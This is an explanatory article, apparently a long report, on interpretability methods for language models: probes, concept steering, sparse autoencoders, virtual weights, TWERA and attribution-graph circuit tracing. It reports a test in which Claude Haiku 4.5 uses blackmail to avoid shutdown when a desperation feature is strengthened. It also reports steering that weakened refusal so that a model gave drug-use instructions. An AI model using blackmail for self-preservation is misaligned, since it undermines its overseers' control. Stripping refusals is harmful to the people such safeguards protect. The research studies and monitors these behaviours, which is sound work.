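*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that a probe can make accurate predictions from a model's activations along a direction that barely affects the model's output. It compares an ordinary least-squares probe, which only minimizes prediction error, with ridge probes, which also penalize large weights. One of its two tests used a hidden Markov model, a simple random process with states that an observer cannot see. On held-out data, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe that worked best for interventions. But changing the activation along the least-squares direction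 had virtually no effect on the output, while using the ridge probe changed the output mostly as intended. The activations varied very little along the least-squares direction. Checking the least-squares probe on new data did not expose the problem in this test, but it did in the other one, which used the language model Llama-2-7B.

### Steering toward 512 concepts

The largest recent test of concept vectors is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in February 2026. The researchers looked for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, moods, places a person might love, areas of expertise and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

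For each concept, the researchers needed about 100 prompts that activated it and about 100 that did not, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used such prompts in a follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They asked a model for its thoughts on statements such as "Money can't buy happiness", and half the prompts also told it to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

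An algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine then finds the direction. It fits a function $f$ that predicts from an activation whether the prompt included the concept, and computes how $f$ changes around each of the $n$ training activations:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i) \, \nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

Directions that matter for the prediction are large in $M$. The algorithm refits $f$ with more weight on those directions, repeats this several times, and takes the largest direction in the final $M$ as the concept vector $v$. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ to its activations at nearly every layer while it writes. A negative multiple suppresses the concept.

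Finding a concept's vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. When the researchers strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" and asked about a photograph of Earth from Apollo 17, the model's answer attributed the photograph to a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. When they weakened "refusal", a model gave instructions for using cocaine. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the researchers could only test models with public weights.

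A failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because success can depend heavily on technical choices. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and varied which formatting token at the end of the prompt supplied the activation used to find the vector. With the token from the original study, they could steer 49.3% of the concepts. Choosing the token separately at each layer, according to how strongly it attended to the added instruction, raised this to 78.2%, and further changes brought it to about 95%. For fears alone, switching from one formatting token to another raised the rate from about 10% to about 75%.

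Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction when someone adds it, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering. Suppressing a concept provides better evidence of use. If subtracting the refusal vector stops a model from refusing, the model probably relied on something along that direction. It's also unclear how well the labels fit. The prompts in the marriage example are requests for a performance, so the vector may represent playing an anxious character as much as fear of marriage.

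### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

With a probe or a concept vector, we have to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a whole dictionary of features from activations alone. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} \, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} \, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

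The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. (Some versions use a learned threshold for each feature instead.) The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all these numbers over millions of activations to minimize

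$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ is a penalty for using many features and $\lambda$ sets its strength. TopK versions don't need the penalty because $k$ already limits the number.

Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions in the plane, $k$ is 1, and the activation is $2v_1 + v_2$, so concept 1 is present at strength 2 and concept 2 at strength 1. The scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE keeps only the first and reconstructs the activation as $1.5v_1$, with a squared error of 0.75. It misses concept 2 because the overlap with concept 1 cancels concept 2's score.

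Real dictionaries are far larger. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the sparsest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 were trained with a target of 10 to 20 active features per token, and the densest with a target of 60 to 150.

The directions produced by training have no names. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or they give the texts to another language model and ask for a description. The label is a guess about what activates the feature, and may not describe how the feature affects the model's output.

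An SAE may offer little advantage when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known concepts. The stronger reason to use an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

SAEs can also help check what a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used one to break a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's behavior was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for matching the probe's direction and 1%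 for random features. So this probe relied partly on features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone were not enough to identify them.

### The days of the week

Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle. The months do too. If we number the days $a$ from 0 to 6, the position of each day is roughly

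$$\left( \cos \frac{2\pi a}{7}, \ \sin \frac{2\pi a}{7} \right)$$

Engels and colleagues propose a test for whether the two coordinates can be treated as separate concepts. A representation is reducible if we can rotate it so that it splits into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together. The circle meets neither condition, at least approximately. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

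The researchers tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with about 7 expected from random guessing.

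In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, rather than by moving around the circle like the hand of a clock. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the month question into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14. The model combines the two numbers at the last token around layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because the circle can carry the information that the month is August without being where the addition happens.

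Positions between the days on the circle may also represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then had the model predict what hour a train leaves. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

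Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, that happen to lie in a circle. When they steered at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. It changed more smoothly when they steered close to the output, as earlier researchers had done. They caution that the result may not apply to a concept like color, because days of the week are already discrete.

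If that is right, regions describe the weekdays better than a single direction or a smooth curve. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) developed a method that divides activation space into many regions and describes each activation by the center of a region and its position relative to that center. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the method often steered the models more effectively than SAEs did.

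### Dictionaries that disagree

Even when a dictionary reconstructs activations well, its features may not match the concepts that people would list. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives examples of two common problems. In feature splitting, a dictionary has one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a feature for female names stops responding to "Lily" because a more specific feature responds to it instead. Anyone who relied on the label "female names" would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent "Lily" as a female name.

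The training objective encourages absorption because the SAE needs one active feature instead of two if the "Lily" feature also supplies the "female name" part of the activation. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for absorption in features for the first letter of a word and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues illustrate a related problem with colored shapes. With three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary, even if the model itself represents color and shape separately.

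They then tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on the same units, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all for the same layer of GPT-2. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. For instance, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

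Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are not basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, Germany and famous people. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, versus 20% by chance. The breakdown is far from exact, however, because the parts captured only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

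The features also depend on what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. One reconstructs the activation at each token, and the other reconstructs the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation. The researchers tested both on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The token-level SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-level SAE's most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

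Curved concepts may explain some of this disagreement. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE often covers a curve with many features that each respond to a small stretch. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve, so two training runs can give different features without either being wrong. Curvature would also explain why steering with a single feature often works poorly, since doing so pushes the activation off the curve.

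Better training can reduce splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages the smaller ones to keep general features such as "punctuation". But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that different training runs may still learn different features.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs with several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. We can divide a country into provinces or river basins, and both divisions support true and useful statements about it. Likewise, "blue square" may be a good unit for predicting when a model will mention blue squares, even if "blue" and "square" are better for explaining how it handles a shape it has never seen in blue.

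This reply is convincing for tasks that have their own test of success. For example, Anthropic's researchers use SAE features to investigate conversations in which a model behaved in a concerning way, and then use some of those features to monitor other conversations. A feature that reliably flags the behavior is useful for monitoring even if another dictionary would have split the model's activations into different features.

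Feature dictionaries are less convincing as evidence for claims about everything a model represents. Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary before training it, so that number does not measure how many concepts the model has. The model may also represent deception even if a dictionary has no feature for it, since a larger dictionary or one trained on whole turns might have one.

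## What counts as a connection between two concepts

If a dictionary has a feature for Texas and another that raises the logit of "Austin", and both are active on the Dallas prompt, we still don't know whether the Texas feature caused the Austin one to activate. Researchers call features "connected" in at least five senses, and two features can be connected in one sense but not in another.

| Sense | What we measure for features A and B | What it can show |
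|---|---|---|
| Nearness | The angle between their directions | A and B are probably related in meaning |
| Firing together | How often both are active on the same tokens | A helps us predict B |
| Fixed weight | How strongly B responds to what A writes | A could influence B |
| Influence on one prompt | A's activation times its weight to B | A led to B on this prompt, if the calculation matches the model |
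| Intervention | The change in B when we change A | A led to B, if removing an active A weakens B |

Texas and Oklahoma may well have similar directions, but the model can represent either one without going through the other. Features for Texas and for cattle ranching may often fire together only because the same articles mention both. A fixed weight from feature A to feature B shows that A can affect B, but A may be inactive on the prompt we care about.

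Only the last two senses can support the claim that A led to B on a particular prompt. Researchers usually calculate one concept's influence on another for a given prompt in a simplified stand-in for the model, so the result is a hypothesis about the model itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared the calculated influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the calculation is a good guide to the effect of the intervention but can't replace it.

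What an intervention can show also depends on whether it adds or removes a feature. As with steering, adding the Texas feature while the model processes an unrelated prompt can show only that it is able to strengthen the Austin feature. Removing it while the model processes the Dallas prompt tests whether it strengthened Austin in that case, although if nothing changes, another part of the model may have compensated.

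### Virtual weights

Most work on fixed weights between features uses transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing an activation. Its encoder reads the MLP's input and its decoder writes an approximation of the MLP's output, so each feature reads along one direction and writes along another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, split the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ into two factors:

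$$\text{contribution}_{i \to j} = a_i \, V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$$

Feature $i$ adds $a_i V_{ij}$ to the input of feature $j$. The activation $a_i$ of feature $i$ depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ is the same on every prompt. It is the dot product of the direction $d_i$ that feature $i$ writes and the direction $e_j$ that feature $j$ reads. If feature $i$ has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of 0.1 to feature $j$, it adds 0.5 to feature $j$'s input. Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which a feature can write to several later layers, so they add up the directions it writes before the layer where feature $j$ reads, then take the dot product.

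Virtual weights cover only the influence that passes directly through the residual stream at one token position. A feature can also influence another through attention or through features in between.

Virtual weights and nearness both come from dot products, but nearness compares the directions that represent two features, while a virtual weight compares what one feature writes with what the other reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied the virtual-weight comparison to attention heads, neurons and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the written and the read direction. Wang describes the result as a map of the channels that the weights permit, rather than of how those channels are used on any given input. Such a map can be a good guide to where to look, but it took an intervention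 to show what one group of attention heads found this way did. Removing the group destroyed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt.

### Interference

Some virtual weights are large by chance. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. Wang counts about 630 million possible connections in this model. With that many random pairs, we would expect the largest cosine to be around 0.2.

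Superposition makes accidents of this kind unavoidable, because features with overlapping directions pick up each other's signals. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting connections interference weights and describe them as essentially noise. Two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight between them, and that weight will never affect what the model does on ordinary text.

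*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Partway through the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions to the output outweigh this one.

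Keeping only the large weights does not remove interference, because Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. They had more success ranking weights by how much each changed the output probabilities. Dropping the least effective 70% raised the model's average prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But writing out every virtual weight expanded the model to about 331 million weights, and nearly half of those they sampled improved predictions on average. That leaves tens of millions of useful connections to interpret in a single-layer model. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better filter.

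### Correcting for co-activation

In large models, researchers need a cheaper filter. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features fire together, and call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij} \, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $i$ is the source feature, $j$ is the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active.

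Suppose feature A has a virtual weight of 0.8 to B and 0.1 to C. A and B never fire together. A and C both fire at strength 5 on the same 2% of tokens, and C fires on no other tokens.

| | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ | 0 | 0.02 × 5 × 5 = 0.5 |
| $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ | Any positive number | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 |
| TWERA | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.5 |

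A's connection to B is eight times as strong as its connection to C when measured by virtual weight, but A has no connection to B, only to C, when measured by TWERA.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

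But the correction depends heavily on co-activation. If C also fired at strength 5 on another 2% of tokens, without A, then $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ would double and the TWERA from A to C would fall to 0.25, even with the same weight between them. Different text could therefore produce a different ranking for the same model. Ameisen and colleagues also report that many extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA values, so the method does more than remove interference.

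*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) criticizes TWERA for this dependence on the dataset. Its alternative keeps only unusually large virtual weights, uses them to guess which tokens activate a feature, and then runs the model to check each guess. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. The paper warns that weights alone can mislead for the many features that respond to context instead.

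### Predicting which features steer

If TWERA captures real connections, it should help predict the results of interventions. Anthropic reported a small test of this in May 2026. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", at least two features related to green are active. Both fire on similar text and directly promote similar words. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

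The downstream features with the highest TWERA values explain the difference. The feature that matters connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the other connects to features for writing colors as hex codes, the six-character codes used in web design. This suggested a new prediction, which proved correct. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

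They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
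| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the promoted words did, but even the best score was closer to a random score than to a perfect one. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

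The method may be most useful for narrowing down candidate features in a safety investigation. Anthropic's researchers examined several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model use blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

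### Two concepts with a common cause

Suppose a passage about food activates both A and C from the example above. When both fire at strength 5, A's virtual weight of 0.1 adds only 0.5 to C's activation, so removing A would lower C from 5 to about 4.5. Most of C's activation comes from the features that detect food. But predicting C from A alone would give a perfect match, with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.1.

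This is a risk for CircuitLasso, a method that Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It infers connections from recorded activations, without intervening on the model. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer over many inputs, CircuitLasso finds the table of connections $A$ that minimizes

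$$\lVert Z_2 - A^{\top} Z_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in predicting later features from earlier ones. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the connections, which pushes weak ones to zero.

On 17 tasks with known circuits, the circuits CircuitLasso found differed from the correct ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for a leading method that estimates the effects of interventions. CircuitLasso was three times as fast. The tests involved components such as attention heads and MLPs, mostly in small models built for the purpose.

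Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection about grammar. Many links looked sensible. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" connected to similar features in several consecutive layers. But the method also linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later "-self" feature. The researchers call this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of words often appeared in the same sentences.

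They also found a link from a feature for eating to a later one for hunger. This link could be right even though people usually get hungry before they eat, since a model that reads "ate" might infer that someone was hungry. But the regression could produce the same link if some other information about food activated both features. To find out, we could remove the eating feature and see whether the hunger feature weakens. Yin and colleagues caution against reading the size of a connection as an exact causal effect.

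### A concept that suppresses another

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress the "can't answer" features. These stay active when the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin. We therefore need to mention inactive features to explain why the model answers a question about Jordan.

Co-activation is a poor measure of connection when one feature suppresses another. If feature A has a virtual weight of −0.8 to feature D and reliably keeps it off, the two never fire together, so their TWERA is zero. A and B, whose connection never has any effect, get the same score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on co-activation will miss important suppression.

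The usual calculation of influence on one prompt misses it too, because the calculation includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when we can guess a suitable comparison. Otherwise, we would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

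Suppression can also help limit a feature to the concept it represents. The tiny model that Turner and colleagues studied has a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Line breaks and other whitespace send it similar signals through attention, but it stays off for other whitespace because those tokens have strong negative weights to it.

### A concept that changes where attention looks

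Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues use treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The final "Aunt" matters mainly because it directs attention to the name that followed the first "Aunt". Changing a feature to test its effect can also miss this influence if the researcher holds attention fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

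Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break attention itself into features. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by computing a score from the activations at both positions. If we write each activation as a sum of features, the main part of the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, \big( u_i^{\top} W_{QK} \, v_j \big)$$

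Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activations and directions of the features at the current position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the earlier position, and $W_{QK}$ is a table of weights specific to the head. Each term is a product, so it is zero if either feature is inactive. An arrow from a single concept cannot represent this dependence on both features, just as separate word scores could not describe the machine whose output depended on both "capital" and "Dallas".

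In the Aunt Sally example, one such pair involves features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the "Sally" token, only when computing attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical aunt names instead. To get this effect, they had to remove the features in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

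They also asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend to "banana" when the stated color fits, and others attend to it when the color does not fit. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". In this case, the connection runs from a pair of concepts to a judgment about whether they match.

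The method does not fully explain which tokens a head attends to. Positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to one token because the scores for all the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can see those scores but have to find the important ones by hand.

### Adding up the effects

Explanations usually involve several features at once, so it matters whether we can predict their joint effect by adding up their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on three models and six behaviors, such as copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and removed hundreds of different combinations of them. They then tried to predict the model's behavior from the set $S$ of features that remained:

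$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{\substack{i < j \\ i, j \in S}} \theta_{ij}$$

The $\theta_i$ are the separate effects of features, and the $\theta_{ij}$ are the extra effects of pairs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual behavior on new combinations averaged 0.978 with separate effects alone and 0.996 with pairs included. So adding up the separate effects works well here, although including pairs improved the predictions for every model and behavior.

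The results also depended on the choice of features. When Ma and colleagues divided the same part of the activation along randomly rotated directions instead of SAE features, adding the separate effects worked less well in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained with SAE features and about 12% with rotated directions. This is some evidence that SAE features are more than an arbitrary way to divide up an activation, even if different dictionaries give different results.

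Addition worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published directions and measured the effect on 1,400 difficult exam questions. Predicting the combined effect by adding the separate effects gave a rank correlation of only 0.587 and left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including the effects of pairs improved these figures to 0.779 and 39%. One possible reason is that steering pushes activations further from their usual values. Consistent with this, halving the size of the removals in the earlier experiment made addition more accurate in eight of the nine cases they checked.

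## Tracing the connections behind one answer

Explaining an answer takes more than measuring how one feature influences another, because even a short prompt activates hundreds of features, and most of them influence many others. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which follows these influences from the words of a prompt to the next token. It produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes include active features, words of the prompt and possible outputs, and the arrows are direct influences between them. The researchers build a stand-in for the model out of features, trace the influences in the stand-in, and then test what they find on the original model.

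### Replacing the MLPs

The MLPs cause much of the difficulty. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ makes the effect of one input depend on the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps imitate the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read there, then

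$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} \, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a learned threshold, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of the real MLP output $y^\ell$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\big(c \, \lVert W_{\text{dec}, i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^\ell\big)$$

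The first term is the imitation error. The second penalizes active features, where $\lambda$ and $c$ are adjustable constants and $\lVert W_{\text{dec}, i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the size of everything that feature $i$ writes. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merges them into features at layer 1, and the average path length falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The longer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter one does not show. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model also works that way.

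The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for each model averaged 88 active features per token on the small model and 235 on Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs in the small model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of the cases tested. These cases included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

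### From a stand-in to a graph

The stand-in picks a different token from the original model half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then add an error term to the stand-in at every layer and token position. Each error term is the difference between the real MLP output and the stand-in's imitation of it. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization (the rescaling step) at the values recorded during that run. The adjusted stand-in then produces exactly the same output as the model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

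Freezing also simplifies the calculation, because only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between any two features. The influence of one feature on another is therefore again the first feature's activation times a weight. This weight is the sum over all routes from the first to the second that don't pass through other features. Unlike a virtual weight, it includes routes through attention, so it can change from prompt to prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 4, and half of it comes from the Texas feature.

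The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by scoring each node's influence on the output along all paths, using the same kind of matrix sum as CAGE, and dropping the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by 20%. On one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered a score for how completely it accounts for its important nodes from 0.87 to 0.70.

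Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. For example, they gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers treated the three features as one node.

Finally, they test the graph by intervening on the original model. They usually set the features in a group to the negative of their normal activations, which is a stronger change than removing them, then check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They keep attention fixed and choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect on the output. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the existence and direction of an influence than for its size.

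### The route through Texas

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, which promotes "Austin". The "capital" group activates the group for saying a capital, which also promotes "Austin". The Dallas group promotes "Austin" directly as well as through the Texas group.

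The researchers settled their labels and groups before measuring any interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and Austin features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and saying "Austin", but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues give more weight to these changes in output than to the changes in other features, because their method of intervening automatically makes some of the feature changes agree with the graph.

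To find features for another state that could replace Texas, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". A group of California features appeared where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, but for some that were not US states, they had to activate the replacement features more strongly before the answer changed.

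The swap to California is good evidence for the two-step route. But it does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose the strength of the swap.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same approach to a medical question. They told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and received their strongest input from the pregnancy features. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented.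 They present this as a single textbook case and caution against treating it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers.

### Adding 36 and 59

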